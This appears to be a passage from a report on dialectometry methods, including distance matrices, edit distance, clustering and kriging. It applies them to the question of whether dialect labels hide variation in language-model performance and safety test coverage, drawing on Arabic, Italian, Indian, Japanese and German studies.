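Even a perfectly consistent score would not show the direction in which a sentence departs from the standard. Keleg and colleagues give versions of "the man cheered us" at several levels of dialectness. At the medium level, an Egyptian might write *ir-rāgil basaṭna* and a Syrian *iz-zalame basaṭna*. The verb is the same, but the words for "the man" are unrelated. A model could process one sentence correctly but not the other, even if both had the same score.

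Shaban and Habash (2025), in *The Arabic Generality Score*, add a second measure, which estimates how widely Arabic speakers use a word. *Lēsh* ("why") and *māfi* ("there isn't") are not standard Arabic, but people use them in many countries. Other words are equally far from the standard but common in only one area. Together, the two measures separate four kinds of expression:

| | Used in few varieties | Used in many varieties |
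|---|---|---|
| Close to the standard | formal words that people rarely use in conversation | *as-salāmu ʿalaykum* ("hello") |
| Far from the standard | local dialect words | *lēsh*, *māfi* |

The calculation starts with the same sentences in standard Arabic and up to 25 city dialects. Software matches each word with its counterparts in the other varieties, then measures how much its spelling differs from the closest counterpart in each, giving a score, *d*, from 0 to 1. The measure allows for spellings of the same word that differ only because of local pronunciation. For instance, people in Beirut pronounce *qalb* ("heart") without the *q* and sometimes spell it that way.

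A formula then turns each difference into a number close to 1 for a match and close to 0 for an unrelated word:

*f*(*d*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−20(0.5 − *d*)))

A difference of 0.3 gives 0.98, and a difference of 0.7 gives 0.02. The word's generality score is the average of these numbers across the varieties. If a word has an identical counterpart in three of five varieties and a completely different one in the other two, it scores about 0.6.

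Shaban and Habash trained a model to predict these scores for words in new sentences. Because one local word can make a whole sentence sound foreign, they describe basing a sentence's score on only its least general words. In one tweet, the two lowest scores were 0.229 and 0.139, for words meaning "suffocating" and "tolerating". Their harmonic mean, an average that gives more weight to low values, was 0.17. Raters had accepted the tweet in only one of 11 countries, a share of 0.09. Across 1,000 tweets, the model's predictions typically differed from the raters' shares by 0.27, only slightly better than the 0.29 from looking up the words in a list, so the current software is less convincing than the idea behind it.

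Level of dialectness and generality together don't identify where a word is used. A word used only in Rabat and one used only in Sanaa can have equally high dialectness and equally low generality. The set of countries where each word is valid can distinguish them, but only at the level of the countries listed, and it treats Morocco as equally far from Yemen and Algeria. Choosing a test variety between Tunis and Tripoli requires a distance for each pair of varieties.

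## The case for measuring dialects as a continuum

Dialectometry measures the linguistic distance between every pair of places in a survey. To compare the dialect of a town between Tunis and Tripoli with those of the two cities, a researcher could ask people in all three places what they call the same list of things, then count how often the answers differ between each pair of places. The researcher would not have to decide first where Tunisian Arabic ends and Libyan Arabic begins.

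The French linguist Jean Séguy founded dialectometry in the early 1970s with data from an atlas of Gascony, in south-western France. Isoglosses for different words rarely coincide, so a dialectologist could move a border by choosing another word. Séguy instead added up the differences across all the words. Hans Goebl, in Salzburg, refined the statistics, and researchers in Groningen later extended them to fine differences in pronunciation. In *Measuring dialect differences*, Nerbonne and Heeringa explain that researchers who measure can also pick words at random, which guards against favouring features that suit a theory.

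*The geographical configuration of a language area influences linguistic diversity* (2019) notes that comparing each variety with one standard doesn't show how much the other varieties differ from each other. A distance for each pair of varieties also provides this information, which a level of dialectness lacks.

### From a word list to a matrix

Suppose a fieldworker asks for the same 100 words in three villages along a road, A, B and C. The simplest method, which Séguy used, counts two answers as either the same or different, and the distance between two villages is the share of words that differ. These distances form a distance matrix. In this invented example, A and C differ on 30 words, and B differs from each of them on 20.

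| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

These figures show that B is more than a mixture of its neighbours. In a pure mixture, B would match both neighbours wherever they agree and one of them wherever they differ, so the distances from A to B and from B to C would add up to 0.30. They add up to 0.40, so B must have some words of its own. For instance, all three villages could differ from one another on ten words.

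The same sum could help a safety tester to find places with interdialect forms, which tests in the two neighbouring varieties would miss.

### Measuring a difference in pronunciation

In careful phonetic transcriptions, almost every word differs a little from one place to the next, so counting identical words would make all villages look equally far apart. Dialectometrists therefore use edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of sounds one must insert, delete or replace to turn one pronunciation into another.

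Nerbonne (2009), in *Measuring the Diffusion of Linguistic Change*, illustrates this with *afternoon* in the American South and North. Software lines up the two transcriptions so that as many sounds as possible match:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | æ | ə | f | t | ə | – | n | ʉ | n |
| North | æ | – | f | t | ə | r | n | u | n |
| Cost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

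The southern speaker glides into a second vowel at the start, the northern speaker pronounces the *r*, and the two use different vowels for *oo*. That makes three operations over nine aligned positions, or 3 ÷ 9 = 0.33. Some researchers divide by length so that long words don't count for more than short ones, while others keep the raw total, which here is 3.

One could also give less weight to replacing a sound with a similar one, since the two *oo* vowels are much closer to each other than either is to *a*. In tests on Norwegian and Dutch, however, giving every replacement the same weight did no worse.

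The distance between two places is the average over all *n* words on the list:

*D*(A, B) = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) ÷ *n*

According to Nerbonne, a list of 30 words is normally enough for a consistent result, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.80. This statistic measures how well the words agree with one another, and its maximum is 1. The distances also correlate at about 0.7 with Norwegian listeners' judgements of how different the dialects are, so they account for about half of the variation in those judgements. That is good enough to tell a near neighbour from a distant one, but a tester shouldn't rely on a small difference between two candidates.

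### How speech changes with distance on the map

Séguy's first publication on the subject, in 1971, compared how far apart places in Gascony were on the map with how much their vocabulary differed. The differences grew quickly at first and then levelled off, and Séguy fitted this curve to them:

lexical distance = 36 × √log₁₀(kilometres + 1)

The curve gives a linguistic distance of about 37 for villages 10 km apart and 51 for villages 100 km apart, so a tenfold increase in geographic distance raises the difference in vocabulary by less than half. Nerbonne proposes the name "Séguy's curve" and reports the same general shape in six other collections of pronunciations. The last column below is the squared correlation, the share of the variation in linguistic distance that geographic distance accounts for.

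| Area | Places | Material | Correlation with geographic distance | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 424 | 562 items | 0.62 | 39% |
| Germany | 201 | 186 words | 0.57 | 32% |
| US Atlantic states | 826 interviews | 151 items | 0.51 | 26% |
| Bulgaria | 197 | 156 words | 0.49 | 24% |
| Gabon (Bantu languages) | 53 | 160 concepts | 0.47 | 22% |
| Norway | 15 | one short fable | 0.41 | 17% |

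The pattern holds in very different societies, including Gabon, where farmers often moved until recently, but in every case geographic distance explains less than half of the variation. Testers with no better data could use it as a rough first estimate of linguistic distance, though it is a poor substitute for collecting words from speakers.

Nerbonne also ran a simulation that helps explain why the curve flattens. Each of several thousand imaginary places had 100 features that could match those of a central place or differ from them, and places further away had more chances to change. Near the centre, almost every change created a new difference, but far away, many changes hit features that already differed, and some made them match the centre again. For testers, this means that a variety is a good stand-in only for places fairly close to it. Beyond a certain range, a variety from 300 km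 away may be hardly better than one from 600 km away.

Another complication is that new forms may jump between cities. In the 1970s, Peter Trudgill suggested that two towns influence each other in proportion to

*P*₁ × *P*₂ ÷ *d*²

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are their populations and *d* is the distance between them, as in the law of gravity. If this is right, Tunis and Tripoli could share recent expressions that villagers between them don't use, and tests in the two cities would say little about the villages. The Dutch evidence that Nerbonne reviews is mixed. Among 52 towns in the north-east, population had no visible effect on dialect differences. In a later sample from the whole Dutch-speaking area, with more large towns, it accounted for 6%. Size probably matters somewhat, but far less than distance does.

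### Maps and groups

A matrix for 424 places contains 89,676 distances, too many to read as a table. Multidimensional scaling turns them into a picture by giving each variety a position, then shifting the positions until the distances between them match the linguistic distances as closely as possible. The method uses no geographic data, so if the result looks like a map of the Netherlands, the resemblance comes from the dialects.

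The match is rarely perfect, and researchers report the remaining error as "stress". In a common version,

stress = √( Σ(*m*ᵢⱼ − *d*ᵢⱼ)² ÷ Σ*m*ᵢⱼ² )

where *d*ᵢⱼ is the linguistic distance between varieties *i* and *j*, *m*ᵢⱼ is their distance in the picture, and the sums run over all pairs. A stress of 0 means that the picture reproduces the matrix exactly.

In the three-village example, A and C are each 0.20 from B and 0.30 from each other. On a straight line, the best solution puts B in the middle, 0.17 from each neighbour, which leaves A and C 0.34 apart. The squared errors are 0.0009, 0.0009 and 0.0016, and the stress is 0.14. In two dimensions, the villages form a triangle whose sides match the measured distances exactly, and the stress falls to 0. B now sits off the line between A and C because it has words that neither of them uses.

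To map dialects across a whole country, researchers often reduce the distances between them to three dimensions and show these as amounts of red, green and blue, so that a continuum appears as a gradual change of colour. Such maps leave out some of the variation. *Sources of convergence in indigenous languages* (2022), a study of Yucatec Maya in Mexico, first mapped the pattern expected if geographic distance alone shaped the dialects. Even for this artificial pattern, three dimensions reproduced only 74% of the variation in the distances. Someone looking for untested varieties should therefore use a colour map for an overview and then go back to the distance matrix.

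Clustering, which Goebl introduced to dialectometry, produces groups instead of positions. One common procedure joins the two closest varieties, then the next closest varieties or groups, until it reaches the number of groups the user wants. The distance between two groups is the average distance over all pairs with one member from each group.

This procedure yields borders even if there are none in the data. For example, four villages in a row, A to D, might each differ from the next by about 0.10. A fieldworker measures 0.10 between A and B, 0.11 between B and C, and 0.10 between C and D. The software joins A with B and C with D, so the dialect border runs between B and C. A second fieldworker measures 0.11, 0.10 and 0.12. The software now joins B and C first, then adds A, and leaves D as a separate dialect. Differences too small to be meaningful have moved the border by one village.

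In *Finding dialect areas by means of bootstrap clustering*, Heeringa identifies this instability as the method's weakness. Bootstrapping is a partial remedy, in which the researcher repeats the clustering many times with different random selections of the words and trusts only the groups that recur. In the four villages, the border would tend to move between runs, a sign that it may not exist. A safety team that clusters Arabic into ten groups without this check will still get ten labels, but could have the same problem between them as with a list of countries.

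### Evidence for real borders

*Dialect areas and dialect continua* (Heeringa and Nerbonne, 2001), the best-known test of the continuum view, compared pronunciation along a chain of 27 Dutch towns and villages. It found that geography accounted for between 65% and 81% of the variation. The national surveys found far less, probably in part because they compare places in every direction across a country rather than along a single line.

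The study addresses a puzzle from Chambers and Trudgill. A traveller walking from village to village notices many small changes but hardly ever a large one. This may reflect a real continuum, or the traveller may be comparing each village only with the last one and losing track of how much has changed since the start. Measured distances, which don't depend on memory, supported the continuum overall, but at the borders of well-established dialect areas they deviated widely from the values predicted from geography.

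Both results can be true because a high percentage of variation explained by distance is weak evidence against a border. Imagine ten evenly spaced villages along a road, where each step from one village to the next changes the dialect by 0.02, except for one step in the middle that changes it by 0.08. That step is a border by any ordinary standard. Yet across all 45 pairs of villages, geographic distance accounts for 90% of the variation in dialect. A tester who saw only the 90% might conclude that speech changes evenly along the road.

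Dialect borders often follow obstacles to travel. In Norway, the correlation between dialect differences and distance rose from 0.41 to 0.54 when researchers replaced straight-line distance with travel times from the late nineteenth century, when fjords and mountains forced long detours. In the flat Netherlands, travel time closely tracks distance, so it makes no difference which one researchers use. Jeszenszky and Weibel, in *Measuring boundaries in the dialect continuum*, also accept that physical barriers can cause abrupt changes, although they regard linguistic boundaries as artificial because someone always has to choose a definition and a scale.

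Dialect differences also follow political history. *Evolution within a language* (2018) compared the dialects of Finnish municipalities. Geographic distance by itself explained the largest part of the differences, but its separate contribution was much smaller once the researchers added administrative history. Together, the two explained most of the variation. Municipalities that are close together have usually belonged to the same administrative units, so it is hard to tell whether proximity or shared administration kept their dialects alike. In other countries, some of the apparent effect of distance could be due to old political borders.

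A thick bundle of isoglosses should therefore show up in a matrix as an unusually large distance between neighbours. But researchers can create such distances by accident. Fieldworkers write down the same sound differently, and if each covers one region, the edge of that region will look like a dialect border. This is why the American figures above come only from interviews by one fieldworker, Guy Lowman, and the Dutch ones leave out Flanders. Safety tests carry a similar risk. If a Tunisian translator writes all the Tunisian prompts and a Libyan translator all the Libyan ones, their personal habits will add to the measured difference between the two countries.

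### Gradual or abrupt?

*A gradient perspective on modeling interdialectal transitions* (Jeszenszky, Stoeckle and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to tell gradual dialect transitions from abrupt ones, using a survey of Swiss German grammar with almost 3,200 respondents in 383 places. Many dialect surveys recorded one elderly man per village, so each village appears to use only one form, and the border between forms looks sharp however much the villagers disagree. The Swiss survey had at least three people in each place, and typically seven, so the researchers could calculate what share used each form.

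They then fitted an S-shaped curve to these shares. Along a straight line across the country, it has the form

share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*x* − *x*₀)))

Here *x* is the position on the line, *x*₀ is the point where half the people use the form, and *s* is the steepness. The share rises from 10% to 90% over a distance of about 4.4 ÷ *s*. That distance is 44 km when *s* is 0.1 per kilometre and 4.4 km when *s* is 1 per kilometre, so the same equation can describe both a continuum and an isogloss.

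For "in order to", Swiss German speakers in the south-west mostly use *für* and those in the north-east mostly use *zum*. In one question about this construction, the curves fitted to the whole map had a steepness of 0.43 for one form and 0.48 for the other. The change was much more abrupt for a question about word order, where the values were 1.05 and 1.16. The transitions for four questions about "in order to" were in different parts of the country, so even a single construction does not have one border.

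The researchers also compared two ways of dividing the map. In the first, they drew a line where the majority form changed, predicted 100% use of a form on one side and 0% on the other, and added up the squared errors. In the second, they set aside a transition zone and added up the errors in the two remaining areas. Leaving out places always lowers the total, so the comparison depends on how much it falls. It fell dramatically for the two "in order to" questions they examined this way, because most of the mixed villages were in the transition zone. It fell much less for the word-order question, because few villages were mixed.

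The transition zones averaged more than 50 km wide for the gradual features and were typically less than 30 km wide for the sharp ones. Some lines across the map had no zone wide enough to measure. These widths roughly indicate how closely a tester would have to sample. Two test sites 60 km apart could lie on either side of a 30 km zone and miss it.

The steepness alone can mislead. One feature had a value of only 0.42 despite its sharp main border, because pockets of mixed use further west had flattened the curve. The division into three zones revealed this border. The method also suits only some features. About 40% of the survey's questions had two main forms facing each other across the map, and Jeszenszky and colleagues present eight of these. Their results show that both kinds of border exist in the same small country, but not how common each is.

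### Differences within one place

Two people from the same street can differ more in how they write than two people of the same age from neighbouring towns. Class, age, schooling and the occasion all affect language, but early dialectometry largely ignored them. *Advances in dialectometry* (Wieling and Nerbonne, 2015) reports that researchers have since moved from explaining variation by geography alone to models that include social factors. For example, *Quantitative Social Dialectology* (2011) combines social factors with the measured distances of hundreds of individual words.

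The age of the data may be an even bigger problem for safety testing. Lowman interviewed Americans in the 1930s. Traditional atlases favoured old people who had never moved away, because the aim was to record rural dialects before they disappeared. Chatbot users are on average much younger and more mobile. An atlas can show large differences between two valleys whose teenagers now text in almost the same way. It will also miss anything that has arisen since the interviews, such as new urban slang.

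Language also varies with register, the style that suits an occasion. The Egyptian president's press event had one speaker in one place, but it would occupy several points in linguistic space because the speaker shifted between standard Arabic and dialect. A full sampling plan would therefore need at least a social and a stylistic dimension besides the geographic ones, and each dimension multiplies the number of prompts.

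### From word lists to typed messages

Dialectometry depends on comparable material, so fieldworkers ask everyone for the same words and know where each person comes from. A chatbot prompt asking how to pick a lock doesn't contain a standard set of words, and the user's location is often unknown.

The prompts in a safety test are easier to compare than the messages of real users. If translators put the same 500 requests into several varieties, the translations already form a kind of word list, and a tester could calculate the distance between each pair of versions. Spelling would distort that distance as a measure of speech. Arabic speakers who use Latin letters may type "where" as *wen* or *ween*, which gives an edit distance of one operation over four positions, or 0.25, even if both writers pronounce the word identically. Arabic script can instead hide a difference in pronunciation, because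 two different vowels may both go unwritten. In either case, the distance would describe the strings that reach the model, which may be more useful for a safety test than an accurate measure of speech.

For ordinary text, researchers have to find features that don't depend on the topic. Counting words is risky, because people who live near the English town of Ludlow mention Ludlow more often, whatever their dialect. Dunn (2021), in *Finding Variants for Construction-Based Dialectometry*, instead counts grammatical constructions, recurring patterns that can be as general as "verb + person + thing" or as specific as *give someone a hand*. Software learned the patterns from a large collection of English web pages. Dunn then trained a classifier to recognise national varieties of English by how often each pattern occurs, and used its mistakes to measure similarity, since two varieties that it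 often confuses are probably close.

This method needs no word list and can pick up differences that no linguist thought to ask about. But it starts from labels, because researchers have to fix the regions in advance. The texts also come from tens of thousands of people, and Dunn acknowledges that they mix individual, social and stylistic variation with regional variation.

A more recent system gives every sentence its own position. In *IDIOLEX*, Kantharuban, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, one for Arabic and one for Spanish, to represent how a sentence is written rather than what it is about. The training data were comments from regional Reddit communities. The researchers scored the closeness of two sentences as 3 if they came from the same comment, 2 if they came from the same author, 1 if they came from the same regional community, and 0 if they came from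 different communities. They assumed that pairs with higher scores are usually more alike in style.

In training, the model compares an anchor sentence with two others and receives a penalty if their similarities don't match this order clearly enough:

penalty = max(0, *λ* − (*r*₁ − *r*₂) × (*s*₁ − *s*₂))

The *r* values are the assumed closeness of the two sentences to the anchor, the *s* values are the similarities that the model calculates, and *λ* is a margin that rises from 0 to 0.5 during training. Suppose the first sentence is by the anchor's author (*r* = 2) and the second comes from another community (*r* = 0). If the model gives them similarities of 0.6 and 0.5, the penalty at the full margin is 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.3, and training widens the gap between the similarities. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.4, there is no penalty. In a second stage, the model also learns to predict dialect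 features taken from linguistics textbooks, which GPT-5 mini had marked in some of the sentences.

The most relevant test compared translations of the same sentences in 25 Arabic city dialects and standard Arabic, so any difference in similarity had to come from the wording. On average, translations from two cities in the same country were the most alike, followed by those from the same dialect region, and then those from different regions. The differences between these groups were statistically significant. On Reddit comments, style similarity correlated only weakly with meaning similarity (0.19 for Arabic and 0.09 for Spanish), so the model was not simply grouping comments by topic.

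The positions also contain some information about particular cities. A simple classifier using them achieved an F1 score of 0.43 in identifying the right variety out of 26, compared with 0.20 for a method that used the underlying language model without this training. Further training on the translated sentences and adding word counts raised the score to 0.66, about the same as the best earlier system's 0.67. In Spanish, sentences that speakers had labelled as both Argentine and European tended to get less clear-cut scores than those with one label, as they should on a graded measure.

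A safety tester could use such a system to locate the prompts in a test set and a sample of real messages, then look for messages with no prompt nearby. The tester wouldn't need a word list or have to know where the writers live. But a position reflects personal style as well as dialect. Two neighbours could have positions far apart because only one writes in long, careful sentences, so a gap in the test set might have little to do with where people come from.

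IDIOLEX also depends on labels more than its continuous space suggests. Most of the Reddit communities represent countries or regions, so the model learns to separate people on opposite sides of a border, even when their speech is nearly the same. The test on parallel sentences doesn't clearly show whether dialects change steadily or jump at every border, because Kantharuban and colleagues grouped the pairs of cities by country and region, and the group averages would look much the same in either case. The cities include Sfax in Tunisia and Tripoli in Libya, but no town from the roughly 300 km between them.

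## Does model performance vary within one dialect label?

A single score for a dialect is a fair summary only if the model does about equally well wherever people speak that dialect. Checking this requires results from many places under the same label, and most studies with such results are about speech recognition. They measure how well software understands people, not how safely it behaves. But a model has to understand a request to recognise that it is harmful, so large differences in understanding within one label would give testers a reason to look for differences in safety too.

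### 223 places in Italy

The most detailed study, *Dialetto, ma Quanto Dialetto?* (Shim and Plank, 2025), covers Italy. It uses Vivaldi, a sound atlas in which speakers from 293 places say the same words and sentences in their own dialects. Shim and Plank excluded places with more distant varieties, such as Greek and Bavarian, which left 223 places, each with recordings of 15 sentences and 20 single words.

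The researchers ran the sentences through Whisper-large-v3, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, without training it on the dialects first. Many Italian dialects have no widely used written form, so they prompted the model to write standard Italian and compared its output with the standard Italian sentence. A dialect sentence can often be translated well in several ways, so they also had a language model write ten alternative versions of each Italian sentence, and the output could match any of them.

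Their main score, chrF2, compares short sequences of characters. If *P* is the share of sequences in the output that also occur in the correct sentence, and *R* is the share of sequences in the correct sentence that also occur in the output, then

chrF2 = 5 × *P* × *R* ÷ (4 × *P* + *R*)

When *P* is 0.6 and *R* is 0.5, the score is 0.52, usually written as 52 out of 100. These are the results for seven of the dialect groups:

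| Group | Places | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuscan | 8 | 51.99 | 62.32 | 72.45 |
| Umbrian | 13 | 48.03 | 54.80 | 70.45 |
| Venetian | 31 | 31.53 | 41.76 | 57.72 |
| Sicilian | 12 | 34.60 | 41.32 | 45.56 |
| Trentinian | 11 | 24.28 | 35.52 | 48.23 |
| Lombard | 23 | 18.50 | 25.84 | 39.07 |
| Sardinian | 14 | 20.04 | 23.69 | 27.50 |

Scores for Venetian range from 32 to 58 depending on the place. This 26-point difference is two thirds of the gap between the Tuscan and Sardinian medians, the highest and lowest of any group. A tester who recorded people in only one Venetian town could therefore get a score as low as 32 or as high as 58, and a table would list either as the score for Venetian.

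The groups' scores also overlap. The best Umbrian place scored 70.45, well above the Tuscan median, and the best Lombard place scored higher than at least a quarter of the Venetian ones. The labels are still useful, though. Every Tuscan place scored higher than every Lombard place, and the Sardinian scores all fell within eight points of one another, so a single score describes Sardinian quite well.

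If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the medians and quartiles imply that roughly 70% of the variation between places is between groups and 30% is within them, where the labels hide it. Within a group, the typical deviation from the average (the standard deviation) is about 6 points. This estimate uses the figures for the separate groups because the summary for all 223 places gives a maximum of 63.25, although one Tuscan place scored 72.45.

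### Distance from the best-scoring place

Standard Italian is based on Tuscan, so the model could be better at dialects that resemble the standard. To test this, Shim and Plank measured how much each place's dialect differed from that of the best-scoring place, which is in Tuscany.

They measured the distances without phonetic transcriptions. A neural network turned each recording of a word into a series of numbers describing the sound. Dynamic time warping then lined up two speakers' series for the same word, stretching or compressing them where one speaker was slower. As with transcriptions, they averaged the differences over all the words. Fieldworkers' transcription habits can't distort these distances, but the speakers' voices may. *Effects of Speaker Bias in Dialect Identification and Automatic Transcription* (Kuparinen, 2026) found that models for identifying dialects were highly affected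 by who was speaking, but models for transcribing them were not.

The correlation between this distance and the chrF2 score was −0.50, so the model tended to do worse in dialects further from the best-scoring one. Distance accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The correlation was −0.54 with BLEU, a similar score based on whole words. Even among the eight Tuscan places, scores tended to be lower further from the best-scoring ones.

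These correlations may be slightly too strong because Shim and Plank chose the reference place for its high score. They acknowledge that it only approximates standard Italian.

Geographic distance can be a misleading guide to how similar dialects are. Gallurese and Sassarese, the dialects of northern Sardinia, belong with those of southern Corsica, and Tuscan has strongly influenced Corsican. On a colour map made by multidimensional scaling, Gallurese and Sassarese resemble Tuscan even though they are across the sea from Tuscany.

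### Predicting the score of an untested place

If performance changes gradually across the map, a model's score for an untested place should be predictable from its scores for nearby places. Shim and Plank compared three ways of making this prediction.

Nearest-neighbour prediction copies the score of the closest tested place. Inverse distance weighting instead averages the scores of several places and gives the closer ones more weight:

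predicted score = Σ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ ÷ Σ *w*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = 1 ÷ *d*ᵢᵖ

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of place *i*, *d*ᵢ is its distance from the untested place, and *p* sets how quickly the weights shrink with distance. Suppose a town 10 km away scored 30 and another 20 km away scored 50. Nearest-neighbour prediction gives 30. Inverse distance weighting gives 36.7 when *p* is 1 and 34 when *p* is 2.

One weakness of this formula is that it treats every place as separate evidence. Suppose two adjoining villages 10 km to the north both score 30, and a village 10 km to the south scores 48. The formula weights the three equally and predicts 36. But the two northern villages are so close together that the second adds little information. If the scores contain little noise, a prediction near 39, halfway between the northern and southern scores, makes more sense.

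Kriging, a method that geologists developed for estimating ore deposits, makes this correction. It starts with a variogram, which describes how much scores differ at each distance:

*γ*(*h*) = Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ)² ÷ (2 × *N*(*h*))

The sum covers all *N*(*h*) pairs of places that are about *h* kilometres apart. If three pairs of places 20 km apart differ by 4, 6 and 2 points, *γ*(20) is (16 + 36 + 4) ÷ 6, or 9.3. The researcher calculates this for many distances and fits a smooth curve, which has three important features:

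- The nugget is the curve's height at very short distances. It comes from measurement error and from real differences between places very close together.
- The sill is the height at which the curve levels off.
- The range is the distance at which it gets there. Places further apart than this say almost nothing about each other's scores.

The curve resembles Séguy's for vocabulary, but it describes the model's scores instead of the dialects. If it were flat from the start, scores from nearby places would predict a place's score no better than scores from distant ones, so the map would not help with prediction.

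Ordinary kriging then predicts a weighted sum of the known scores, Σ *λ*ᵢ*z*ᵢ. To find the weights, it solves one equation for each tested place *i*:

Σⱼ *λ*ⱼ*γ*(*i*, *j*) + *μ* = *γ*(*i*, 0)

*γ*(*i*, *j*) is the height of the curve at the distance between tested places *i* and *j*, and *γ*(*i*, 0) is its height at the distance between *i* and the untested place. The extra unknown, *μ*, makes it possible to require that the weights add up to 1. Because the equations include the distances between tested places, two adjoining villages share their weight.

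Ordinary kriging assumes that the average score is the same everywhere, which is clearly wrong in a country where scores peak in Tuscany. Shim and Plank therefore used regression kriging, which splits each score into a trend and a remainder:

score = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × (linguistic distance from the best-scoring place) + remainder

The method first fits the trend, then applies kriging to the differences between the actual scores and the trend. If the trend gives 40 for a village, but nearby places scored about 3 points above their own trend values, the prediction is about 43. The method needs the village's linguistic distance, so someone must have recorded a few words there. A safety team could collect 20 words much more easily than a full set of translated requests.

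The researchers used 80% of the places to make predictions, 10% to tune the methods and the last 10%, about 22 places, for testing. The errors below are root mean square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.

| Method | Error in chrF2 | Error in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 9.09 | 6.63 |
| Inverse distance weighting | 5.86 | 4.35 |
| Regression kriging | 5.70 | 4.19 |

Averaging over several places helped a lot, but regression kriging was barely better than inverse distance weighting. Linguistic distance probably added little because neighbouring dialects tend to be similarly far from the standard, so the neighbours' scores already reflected it.

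### Would the labels have done as well?

Shim and Plank don't report how well dialect labels predict scores. A tester could use the labels by giving each untested Venetian town the average score of the tested Venetian towns. Comparing these predictions with those from a map matters most for the debate over labels, because it would show whether the map adds anything to the labels.

The group figures suggest that the labels would predict performance fairly well. The standard deviation within a group is about 6 points, so predicting the group's average would give an error of a little over 6, compared with 5.86 for inverse distance weighting and 5.70 for regression kriging. The map may be slightly better, but the estimate is too rough to be sure.

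Nearest-neighbour prediction looks even worse, with an error of 9.09 points. Two places picked at random from the same group would typically differ by about 8.8 points (6.2 × √2), so the nearest place was apparently no better a guide than any other place with the same label.

Performance may really vary a lot from town to town, but with only 15 sentences per place, the differences could well be noise. If individual sentence scores at one place had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 15 could easily be off by 5. This error would matter less when comparing places, because every place used the same sentences and some are harder everywhere. But one unclear speaker or bad microphone could still lower a town's score.

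Researchers could score each place on seven of the sentences and then on the other eight. If the same Venetian towns scored badly both times, the differences would not be due to the choice of sentences. To rule out a problem with one speaker, researchers would need recordings of a second person in each town.

The scores also depend on how people spoke when they were recorded. The Sicilian recordings contain a lot of standard Italian, which may be why Sicilian scored almost as well as Venetian even though Sicily is much farther from Tuscany. Someone who uses more dialect at home than the recorded speakers did could get worse results than the Sicilian score suggests.

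Safety tests would need far more prompts per place, because each answer is either safe or unsafe. If a model answered 10% of harmful requests harmfully everywhere, a test with 15 requests per place would still find no harmful answers in about a fifth of the places (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21), and the map would show differences in safety where there were none.

### Indian districts and first languages

Recent work in India also finds that location matters, but less clearly. In *A study on the impact of region specific data on the performance*, Basu, K J and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of speech recognition model on recordings from one district and tested them in other districts where people speak the same language. They covered 25 districts and five languages, and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

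Errors rose in every language when a model was tested on speech from a new district, but the size of the rise varied widely. With the smaller version of Whisper, the average error rate went from 65% to 75% in Maithili, from 34% to 39% in Hindi and from 50% to 51% in Bengali. The correlation between error and geographic distance averaged 0.21 for Whisper and 0.30 for the other model, so distance accounted for less than a tenth of the variation. Each language had only four to seven districts. The training recordings ranged from about half an hour to almost 12 hours per district, so some of the differences could be due to the amount of data rather than the dialect.

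*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 306,230 recorded utterances from 36,691 people in 15 languages. It argues that a single error rate per language masks large differences between regions. District error rates on its map range from about 4% in Nainital, in the north, to 44% in Mannarakkat, in the south. However, each district's rate averages over the languages recorded there, so the map mixes differences between languages with differences within them. One of the best systems had an error rate of 5% in Hindi and 24.8% in Maithili, and a gap like that could create a strong regional pattern even if every Hindi speaker got the same results.

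Any map that predicts performance from location will have trouble with people who have moved. Chhattisgarhi is a language of central India, and error rates for its speakers in the southern state of Tamil Nadu were 55% to 65%. The best systems had rates of about 17% to 18% for Chhattisgarhi overall. Results from neighbouring districts in Tamil Nadu could not have predicted the higher rates, because they would mostly describe speakers of Tamil.

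A person's background can also be a poor guide to how they speak now. *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Cheng, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) tested English speech recognition on people with many first languages. In most of the datasets, errors increased with the distance between the first language and English, although distance explained between 1% and 56% of the variation. In one dataset, whose speakers were all recruited in the United States, errors decreased with distance. Four listeners who tried to tell the native from the non-native speakers in that dataset were right only 59% of the time, so many of the speakers labeled non-native may have sounded much like native speakers.

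### From speech to text

Most safety tests use typed requests, and it is unclear how far these results apply to text. *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (Mizumoto, Fujita et al., 2026) tested how well models translate 20 Japanese dialects into English, from both written and spoken sentences. It defined robustness as the score on dialect divided by the score on standard Japanese. On one set of sentences, a Llama model scored 0.274 for written standard Japanese and 0.230 for written dialect, a robustness of 0.84. For speech, robustness was 0.70, so the smaller relative drop for text is encouraging.

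Dialects that were difficult in writing were usually also difficult in speech. The correlation was 0.85 or 0.91, depending on how the researchers scored the translations. But each speech system contained the same language model as its text counterpart, so the link could be weaker between unrelated systems. For speech, the researchers also compared human dialect speakers with a synthetic voice reading standard Japanese, which may have made the dialects look harder than they were.

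The performance gap between a standard language and a dialect may differ between text and speech. Blaschke, Winkler and Plank (2026), in *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech*, tested whether models could tell what a user wanted from a virtual assistant, such as a reminder. On the same set of requests, the average accuracy of the text models fell from 81.8% in standard German to 58.8% in Bavarian, while that of the speech models fell from 70.6% to 60.8%. One person recorded both versions, so a difference in voices can't explain the speech models' drop.

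Spelling probably explains much of it. Standard German *anzurufen* ("to call") becomes *ozumruafa* in the Bavarian text, and a text model may split this unfamiliar string into pieces that carry little meaning. A speech model receives sounds that are still fairly close to the standard. If this is typical, a map of speech recognition errors would understate the differences among people who type in dialect.

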